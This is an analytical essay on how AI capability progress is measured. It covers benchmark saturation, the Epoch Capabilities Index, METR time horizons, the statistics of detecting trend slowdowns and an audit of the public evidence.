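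Newport's claim about practical leaps is harder to judge. He had expected gains on specific benchmarks, so high scores alone can't show that he was wrong. Wildeford, who was far more optimistic, conceded that benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that reinforcement learning helps most on the same tasks. Marcus had told Newport that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. We would need evidence from paid work to tell whether that has changed.

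Benchmark gains did not slow after GPT-5, at least up to June 2026, although Lambert had expected them to come "a bit more slowly". The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Starting from o1 instead lowers the first figure to 11.5, which would make the later period faster. These figures also count against Understanding AI, which had suggested, with more hedging than Lambert, that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns. Lambert also expected that no clear wall would appear for 6 to 18 months. That has held so far, and the 18 months end in February 2027.

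Marcus predicted that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead for more than "a couple months", which was close. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it on the ECI after two months, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival model to pass it, after three and a half. Lovely predicted that nobody would repeat GPT-4's impact until AI could automate AI research. Judging by the size of the steps, this has also held. The largest step since then is Fable 5.2's five points, compared with 13 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

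Lambert also thought GPT-5 had badly weakened the case for an exponential takeoff, in which AI progress keeps getting faster. The evidence supported him until the summer of 2026, because every record score from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 fell within about two points of the straight line Epoch drew through them. Extended to November, that line puts the score at about 168, with a 90% range reaching about 174, and Fable 5.2 landed at the top of that range. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress also makes a takeoff harder to dismiss than in 2025. But Globaia notes that a one-time jump fits METR's findings as well as a feedback loop does, so it is too early to say whether Lambert was right.

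Other predictions are still open. Wildeford's median date for AGI was 2033, and Marcus's claim that pure scaling won't lead to AGI has no date. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its ECI score can't establish whether it used more, since GPT-5 had already beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute.

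## Why do benchmark graphs flatten, and can many be joined into one line?

Any benchmark with a maximum score eventually flattens, however fast models improve. MMLU, for example, left GPT-5 little room to improve on GPT-4. A hard benchmark is also flat at first, because nearly every model fails it. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Researchers get a longer record by joining many benchmarks into one scale, but the scale's units depend on assumptions they can't fully check using benchmark scores.

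### The same gain at different points on the curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate ability to score with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind much of modern exam scoring. The expected score p on a benchmark is

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%. The discrimination a, which Epoch AI calls the slope, sets how quickly the score rises around that point. The product a(θ − b) is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p).

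Suppose a is 1 and a new model's ability is 0.5 higher than its predecessor's. The visible gain depends on where the predecessor stood.

| Old score | New score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 5% | 2 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 97% | 98% | 1 |

The odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.65 in every row. The gain in points is largest in the middle because the curve is steepest there.

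Gains near the top are also harder to tell from chance. On a test of 200 questions, the typical random error in the difference between two scores is about 5 points if both are near 50%, so a gain of 12 points is well above the error. Near 97%, the error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the gain at that level.

Progress is just as hard to see at the bottom of the curve. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a model that should solve 1% of them will solve none about 60% of the time, and the better model will still solve none 44% of the time. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A graph that stays at zero for years and then shoots up may therefore reflect steady improvement.

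How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, in which models write working code under tight limits, has a slope of 0.08. The table below shows the benchmark scores that the formula predicts for the best released model at half-year intervals, using ECI scores from Epoch's September 2026 edition. A real model's scores can differ from these predictions by several points.

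| Date | Best released model | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI | Expected WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 2% | 18% |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 4% | 23% |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 36% | 45% |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 61% | 54% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 88% | 68% |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 97% | 80% |

The ECI rose 7.6 points in the second half of 2025 and 7.4 in the first half of 2026. Over the same two periods, the expected ARC-AGI score rose 27 points and then 9. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think progress had slowed by two-thirds, while WeirdML would suggest a mild slowdown.

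To go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, models need to gain 2.77/a points of ability. That is about 13 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML. At 15 points a year, frontier models would gain those 13 points in under 11 months and the 35 in a little over two years, which roughly fits Epoch's range of one to three years.

Some benchmarks drop out of use before their graphs look flat. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a reworking of the ECI by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes eight older question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on any model released after mid-2024. Most of the models tested on them had already scored around 90%. The graphs for these benchmarks end without showing how today's models would do.

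### Faulty tasks and changing test conditions

The formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but many benchmarks have a narrower range. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test scores about 25%. Some tasks have a wrong answer in the key, or an automatic check that rejects correct work, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Ho and colleagues note that high error rates limit the achievable score, citing Epoch's reviews of SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, and of OSWorld, in which they operate a computer.

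Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible in this way. A model that scores 88% has solved about 98% of the sound tasks. Readers who take 100% as the maximum will think 12 points are left to gain when there are only 2. Once the best score reaches 90%, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, so models may seem to have stopped improving if the score stays there for a year. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, since the model would have to be giving the same wrong answers as the answer key.

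When researchers know a test's guessing rate and maximum achievable score, they can correct for both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales WeirdML results by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score, then dividing by the maximum minus the guessing rate. On a four-option test with a true maximum of 95%, a raw score of 90% becomes (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 93%.

The true maximum, or ceiling, is usually the harder of the two to find, because someone has to check the tasks. If every strong model gets stuck at 90%, a formula with no ceiling can fit those scores only by treating the remaining tasks as extremely difficult, which distorts more than the top of that one graph. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes a guessing rate for each benchmark but no ceiling, and lists ceilings as a future improvement for this reason.

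A model's score also depends on the prompt, how much computing power it may use for each answer, and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. A better scaffold can raise a benchmark graph even when the model hasn't changed. Changing the benchmark's tasks can also shift the graph, so a line drawn across two versions of a benchmark partly reflects the change in tasks.

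### Joining benchmarks through the models they share

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has built a benchmark with questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a 2025 model, and that scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams, but they can still compare the students if enough of them took more than one.

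Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, so a score of 50% means a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% means its ability is 2 units higher. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark. Model B scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. Model C scores 88% on the new one. B is therefore 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. This puts C 4 units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common.

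With real data the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so Ho and colleagues estimated everything together:

1. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the possible pairs.
2. They set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1 as a starting point.
3. They used the logistic formula to predict each score, then had a computer adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the squared errors were as small as possible. A small penalty kept the values from becoming extreme.
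4. They fixed the zero and the unit of the scale by convention.

The scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen because the scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves each θ − b unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

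The ECI uses the same formula with more convenient numbers. Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number of benchmarks at 41 in June 2026. Epoch stretches and shifts the raw scale to fit its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet).

Old scores move between editions because new results change the estimated difficulty of benchmarks that older models were also tested on. Scores also move when the raw gap between the two anchors changes. Suppose that gap is 0.84 and a model 0.42 above GPT-5 has an ECI of 160. If new data widen the gap to 0.90 and the model stays 0.42 above GPT-5, its ECI falls to 159.3.

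Scores also change when the method changes. Epoch AI's staff page for *Alexander Barry*, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists a report of 4 November 2026 on the index's move to a Bayesian model. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each ability, and Epoch publishes the average.

The joined scale passes some basic checks. Ho and colleagues found that it ranked well-known models much as users would. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Its difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were weaker. Nearly every model was on the flat bottom part of those benchmarks' curves, so Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty.

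A single number also hides differences between models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI on Epoch's page, at 166, but on software engineering alone it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four and predicts held-out scores much better. But its data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different versions of the four abilities. An index with one ability is less affected by sparse data, but it averages over strengths that may be growing at different speeds.

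### How METR reads off a time horizon

METR uses nearly the same curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models that fail it. METR hires skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt its tasks and times them. One task, described by Understanding AI, is to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the human time. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

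METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

p = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for a task and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expected success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours and a k of 0.6 should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

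The smooth curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which tasks it can do at all.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months

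h = h₀ × 2^(m/d), which gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/d.

A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because the logarithm rises by the same amount every month. If the doubling time is seven months, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21. These increases are the same height on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis each is twice as tall as the one before, so the line looks flat until the last few models. A horizon that grew by a fixed number of hours each year would gradually flatten on METR's usual logarithmic graph, although it would still be growing.

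The choice of people to time affects the level of the line more than its slope. METR says its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than professionals who do that work every day. If those professionals were five times as fast on every task, every horizon would shrink to a fifth and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if their advantage varied with task length.

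METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped trend over time because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so without any sign of slowing, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

### Where METR's tasks run out

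The length of METR's tasks limits the time horizons it can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None of the suite's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public graph on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

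To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. It has plenty of both for a two-hour horizon, but few tasks longer than 20 hours. If a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond all the data, so the estimated horizon depends on the curve's assumed shape.

The number of long tasks matters too. Suppose all 31 tasks of eight hours or more were equally long, and a model completed about half of them. Its measured success rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If k is 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about 15 points near the middle of the curve, so a 90% interval on the horizon would run from about half the estimate to twice it. METR fits its curve to every task, but it reports uncertainty of about this size, often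 a factor of two in both directions.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR found that its logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A few such failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve tends to reach 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would reduce a 16-hour estimate to about ten and a half hours. In principle, fixing mistakes on easy tasks could even shorten a model's 50% horizon.

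Once models reach the longest tasks in the suite, it is therefore hard to tell a plateau from continued growth. Models that all score "more than 16 hours" could have horizons of 20 hours or 200. Only longer tasks can show the difference, and each one takes days of skilled human work to calibrate.

The ECI can also reach a limit, though less abruptly. Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. If models mastered benchmarks faster than researchers wrote hard ones, there would eventually be too few results in that range to score new models.

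### Is there a natural unit of ability?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that equal gains should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But benchmark scores fit other scales just as well.

Define a new measure of ability X = e^θ and a new measure of difficulty B = e^b. The logistic formula becomes

p = X^a / (X^a + B^a).

The formula written with X = e^θ predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark as the formula written with θ. If θ goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 in successive years, X goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 to 20. A graph of θ is then a straight line, while a graph of X curves sharply upwards. Because the predictions are identical, no benchmark result could show which graph has the right shape.

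The time horizon is much like X. Epoch says that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours therefore largely show the same progress, though people may think AI is improving by modest, regular steps if they look at the first and exploding if they look at the second.

Hours are a real unit, but they give odd results as a measure of ability. Second Thoughts gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 about 110. The two models came out roughly two months apart. If ability were proportional to hours, the 60 minutes between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computer programs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Few people who used both models would agree. A logarithmic scale avoids this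 result, but matching our intuitions is a weak reason to choose a unit.

Epoch's claim of linearity is best read as a convention, and Epoch partly concedes this when it says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The convention has a reasonable basis, since it treats gains as equal when they multiply the odds of success by the same factor, whether the tasks are easy or hard. But there is no reason to expect AI's economic value or danger to grow by the same amount with every ten points.

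Some conclusions hold on any scale that puts stronger models higher. If the frontier stops rising, it is flat on every such scale. The date when one model overtook another also stays the same, as does the number of months by which one group of models trails another. A gradual bend in a long trend is less secure, because a different scale can straighten it. A smooth change of scale can't put a sharp corner in a straight line, so a corner is more secure than a bend.

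Joining benchmarks can put a sharp bend in the line, however. Suppose two models score 90% and 95% on an old benchmark, and 10% and 20% on a new one. With a slope of 1 for each benchmark, the models are 0.75 units apart on the old one and 0.81 apart on the new one, so one new unit equals about 0.92 old units. But suppose 4% of the old benchmark's tasks are impossible. The models have then solved 93.8% and 99.0% of the solvable tasks, so they are 1.85 old units apart, and one new unit equals 2.28 old units.

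Only the new benchmark can measure later models, and this correction makes all their gains look about two and a half times as large relative to gains in the middle of the old one. The ECI has dozens of benchmarks and many overlapping models, so no single join matters this much. But an error shared by most of the old benchmarks would not average out.

People have treated the ECI and the time horizon as confirming each other. Ho and colleagues found that the joined scores began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024 and noted that this agreed with a possible speed-up in time horizons. The two measures use different tasks, but both place weaker models mostly by their results on older or simpler tasks and stronger models mostly by their results on newer or harder ones. METR's suite, for example, combines 66 tasks that take people up to 30 seconds with much longer ones. If the harder tasks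 separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow, both measures will show a speed-up as models move onto those tasks.

The mix of skills tested may also have shifted in both. Many recent benchmarks test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. As an index adds more of these benchmarks, it gives those strengths more weight, so the newest models rise faster on it than they would have on the old mix.

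Epoch's comparison of four measures partly tests whether joining benchmarks creates an apparent speed-up. Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML is one benchmark with a shallow slope, so it covers a wide range of models without any joins. We would expect its steady line if joins had created the speed-up in the other measures. Epoch offers another explanation, that WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in pace. Researchers could learn more by testing old and new models on one wide-ranging set of tasks under identical conditions.

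Calling progress on the ECI "steady" is therefore a claim about odds. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the odds implied by a model's expected WeirdML score roughly triple each year, and those for ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, rise about 19-fold. Researchers can check these rates against new results, but they can't conclude from them that AI becomes more intelligent or more useful by an equal amount each year.

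## How long must a trend look flat before it is evidence of a slowdown?

The ECI frontier rose 0.3 points in the 103 days between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. By 11 December it had risen another 4.8 points and was back on the line that Epoch AI fits through the records, so anyone who announced a slowdown in early November was proved wrong within six weeks.

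The bigger the slowdown, the less time it takes to detect. If scores keep arriving about every two months and scatter around the trend as they have since September 2024, it takes about four months to establish that progress has stopped, about eight to establish that the rate has halved, and a year and a half to establish that the rate has fallen by a fifth. These figures come from the standard formula for the error in a fitted slope, and they are best cases because real scores break several of the formula's assumptions.

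### The error in a fitted slope

Suppose ability rises in a straight line, and each of n scores misses the line by a random amount of typical size s, independently of the others. The usual way of fitting a line, least squares, then gives a rate with a standard error of

SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is the date of each score and t̄ is the average date. The standard error is the typical distance between the fitted rate and the true one, and about 95% of fitted rates fall within two standard errors of the truth. The sum under the root measures how widely the dates are spread.

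If the scores are evenly spaced over T years, neighbouring scores are T/(n − 1) years apart, and the sum is

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = (T/(n − 1))² × n(n² − 1)/12 = T²n(n + 1)/(12(n − 1)).

Three scores are enough to check this. The middle one falls on the average date and the other two are T/2 away from it, so the sum is T²/2, which is also what the formula gives. The standard error of the rate is therefore

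SE = s / √(T²n(n + 1)/(12(n − 1))).

With a scatter of one ECI point, it works out as follows.

| Window | Scores | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 5.7 points a year |
| 1 year | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 13 | 0.4 |

Going from 7 scores to 13 within the same year cuts the error by about a fifth. Collecting 13 scores over two years, at the original frequency, cuts it by about 60%. Matching that precision within one year would take 59 scores. Waiting longer therefore makes it much easier to tell whether progress has slowed, while more frequent releases help only a little.

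### How far real scores stray from the line

The scatter s is about 1.2 points, estimated from the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's September 2026 table. That is roughly one month of progress at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. The records lie between 2.2 points below the fitted line and 1.6 points above it, and their squared distances from the line add up to 14.7. Dividing that sum by 11 (the 13 records less the two quantities that define a line) and taking the square root gives s. With the actual release dates, the standard error of the long-run rate is about 0.6 points a year.

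A later stretch of scores can then be compared with the long-run rate. Such tests are commonly designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes a score every two months and a scatter of 1.2 points. Its last column also allows for error in the long-run rate.

| Time since the suspected slowdown | Scores | Standard error of the new rate | Smallest change reliably detected |
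|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 5.1 points a year | 14.4 points a year |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 8 months | 5 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 10 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 13 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The wait is four months for a complete stop because that would slow the trend by 14 points a year, and eight months for a halving because that would slow it by 7. The table also assumes that the scatter is already known from the earlier scores. Estimating it from three new scores alone would require an interval more than six times as wide.

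Fits to short stretches of the real records vary as much as this suggests. The 13 records contain ten stretches of four consecutive records, with fitted rates from 7.7 to 18.6 points a year. The lowest rate comes from the stretch from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, between April and October 2025. It was two standard errors from the long-run line and looked like a halving of the rate, but the next four records gave 16 points a year. Two standard errors would be fair evidence of a slowdown if someone had chosen those months in advance. It is much weaker evidence when people notice a stretch because it looks flat, since the flattest of ten stretches will usually give a rate well below the true one.

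Searching for the date of a change has the same problem. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the rate of progress doubled, and it usually detected the doubling within two or three months. But when the rate had not changed, it still reported a doubling in 38% of runs on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The method picks the break date that fits best and then compares the slopes on either side, so random variation has many chances to look like a change. They recommend using it to flag possible changes to investigate further. Doublings are also easier to detect than halvings, because going from 14 points a year to 28 is twice as large a change as going from 14 to 7.

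The simulations support the formula on one point, which is how detection time grows with noise. When Ho and colleagues made the noise eight times as large, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. In the formula, if scores arrive at a constant frequency, the error is inversely proportional to the window's length to the power 1.5, so eight times the noise should need a window four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4).

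The choice of break date can greatly change how much a trend appears to speed up or slow down. Anthropic compared the slope of its own ECI-style scores before and after a chosen earlier model. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the later slope for Claude Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which model marked the break. All the ratios point to faster progress, but a forecaster who used the highest would expect more than twice the pace of one who used the lowest.

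Large changes can show up in a short time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' rules for when to take extra precautions, considers a threshold that is met when progress runs at five times the trend rate or more for three months. On the ECI, five times the trend rate would mean an extra 56 points a year. With three scores in the quarter, that would be about eight standard errors from the trend, while a halved rate would be only one.

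Lengthening the window also has a drawback, because a single line through a long window averages the old rate with the new. If the rate halves from 14 points a year to 7, a line through the last two years still gives 13.7 three months later and 12.9 after six months. It falls to 10.5 only after a year. Comparing the new scores with a fixed earlier trend avoids this delay. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends a fixed baseline period because, if progress speeds up gradually and the baseline moves with it, a trend break may never appear. A gradual slowdown would be missed in the same way. If the rate fell by one point a year every year, no year would differ detectably from the one before, but after five years the rate would have fallen by more than a third.

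### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that scores can fall above or below the trend line, but a series of records includes only scores that beat the previous best. If progress stopped, there might be no new records, and the fitted line would keep its old slope. By 13 August 2026, nine weeks after Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch's table, the frontier was two points below the trend line, but the fit did not include those weeks.

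A long wait for the next record is therefore itself evidence of a slowdown. Since September 2024, records have come every 53 days on average. If they arrived at random at that rate, about one wait in 20 would last more than 160 days. Actual waits have been more regular, and the longest was 104 days, so four months without a record would already be unusual.

Epoch's forecast band points to a similar length of time. The band shows where the next record should fall, with 90% probability, if the trend continues. Fable 5's score stayed inside it until mid-September, about 100 days after the model's release. But the frontier had dropped below the band twice before, for about three weeks before o1 came out in December 2024 and for about four weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. Epoch designed the band for new records, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

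A series of records can also make a real plateau look like slow progress. Suppose developers release 20 equally good models one after another, and each score has an independent random error of 1.2 points. On average, two or three of the later models will beat every earlier score by chance, and the highest score will be about 2.2 points above the models' true level. The highest score tends to rise as more models are released, even if none of them is better. This effect is small compared with a year's progress, but it could make it hard to tell very slow progress from none.

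The errors in ECI scores are not independent either. Epoch AI estimates ability, difficulty and slope jointly, and reports that these estimates are strongly correlated. Its intervals imply a typical error of about 1.5 points per record, but the records scatter around the trend line by only 1.2 points. This suggests that neighbouring models share some of their error, although the difference could be chance. Leaving out low scores may also reduce the scatter.

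An error that stretches the scale changes the estimated rate, unlike one that raises every score by the same amount. If the newer benchmarks exaggerate differences between models by 10%, the estimated rate will be about 1.4 points a year too high, however many models Epoch tests.

The newest scores are also the least certain. Epoch's 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o3 and more than 6 for Fable 5. An essay called *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a reason for this, using a simplified picture of how benchmarks measure ability. If an AI model scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its ECI is known to within about 0.75 points, but at 95% the uncertainty grows to 4 points because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The essay warns that its assumptions are poor near the extremes. Still, the extra noise in the newest scores matters because scores at the end of a line affect its slope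 more than scores in the middle.

The formula's use of release dates adds another error, because a developer may finish training a model months before releasing it. A constant delay shifts the whole line later without changing its slope. But if the delay grows from two months to four over the course of a year, twelve months of releases contain only ten months of progress, and a true rate of 14 points a year looks like 11.7. A single model held back for a month sits 1.2 points below where it should be, which is as large as the usual scatter.

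### Four ways to prepare the data

Because of such problems, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways when it looked for changes in the pace of progress. The methods treat a long wait for a new record differently, but they led to the same broad conclusions.

| Method | What goes into the fit | Effect of a current wait for a record |
|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | None until the next record |
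| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Shows up if new flagship models score poorly |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, entered once for every day | Flattens the line day by day |
| Daily interpolation | Values for every day on straight lines drawn between records | None until the next record |

Tracking named releases partly solves the problem with tracking records, because a flagship model counts even if it disappoints. But companies choose the names, and a trend line through their models mixes the leaders with firms that are catching up.

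The daily maximum is the only method that reflects a wait for a new record while it is happening, but it can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose ability rises steadily at 12 points a year, and a new record comes out every six months in the first year and every month in the second. Between releases, the best available model falls behind the true level, by 3 points on average in the first year and by half a point in the second. Because this gap shrinks, a line fitted to the daily maximum rises about 13.5 points a year. Daily interpolation removes the gap and gives the correct 12, which is why Epoch included it.

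In that example, a line fitted to the releases would also give 12. But that fit is skewed when the rate changes and the releases are concentrated in one part of the period. With the same release dates, suppose the rate is 6 points a year in the first year and 12 in the second. Twelve of the 15 releases come after the first year, so the faster rate gets more weight and the fit gives 9.4 points a year, compared with 9.0 when every day counts equally.

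The same crowding affects how well a curve seems to fit. A curve that misses by 3 points throughout the first year and by 1 point throughout the second has an average error of 2 points when averaged over days, but only 1.4 when averaged over releases. Epoch calculated errors both ways for this reason.

Daily data can look far more precise than they are. The 635 days from o1-mini to Fable 5 contain 13 records, and filling in the days between them adds no measurements. Using 635 as n in the formula would give a standard error of about 0.1 points a year, when the real figure is about 0.6. Epoch checked whether its results depended on a few points by dropping one release at a time from the release data. For the daily data, it dropped blocks of a tenth of the series, because dropping a single day would have changed almost nothing. Epoch describes the check as approximate, not a formal statistical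 test.

### An audit of the public evidence

All of this assumes that enough comparable scores exist. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data. He collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, hoping to relate the computing power used to train each system to its capabilities.

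Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Companies that keep their models closed had mostly stopped disclosing compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lacked an estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had estimates, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster can still plot scores against release dates, but these data can't show whether a flat stretch came from a pause in the growth of computing power or from something else. The cause would affect how long the flat stretch might last.

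Costa also compared the scores of seven systems that METR had tested on both versions of its task suite. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, which means the new version stretches differences by about 21% on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 2% to 39%). A stretch of that size would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, so it could account for most of the fall from 165 days to 131 that METR reported when it switched. It could also hide a slowdown of 17% that began when the new version came in, because a graph that switched from old scores to new ones at that point would have kept the same slope.

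Seven systems are too few to measure the stretch well. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size reliably detects only distortions of about 25% or more, and that detecting one of 10% would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. The result can also depend on how scores are scaled. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, he found almost no stretch using the logarithm of the odds, but a 31% stretch using raw percentages.

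Mixing editions of the ECI causes a similar problem. GPT-4 scores four points lower in the November edition, charted by Globaia, than in Epoch's September table. Comparing GPT-4's September score with Claude Fable 5.2's November score would therefore understate the rate of improvement between them by about a point a year.

The evidence also comes from few sources. In Costa's collection, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's current time-horizon suite. These results share tasks and methods, so they can share errors, and Costa warns against treating them as 52 independent replications. The 73% figure is probably inflated, because METR's 26 systems each have one time horizon at 50% success and another at 80%, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%. Costa also chose the collection's 62 systems partly to suit the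 analysis he had planned, so the percentages describe his sample, not all published results on AI progress.

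## Has the pace of progress been steady since 2023?

Progress has not been steady over the whole period. On the ECI and the time horizon, it was slow for at least a year after GPT-4, then sped up at some point in 2024 and has since been roughly twice as fast as before, or faster. Within the faster period, ECI records stayed close to a straight line until the summer of 2026. Progress was therefore steady only in the sense that its rate was roughly constant before the speed-up and again after it, and the later rate is much better established than the earlier one.

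### The break in the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a change in the trend of scores up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
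| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

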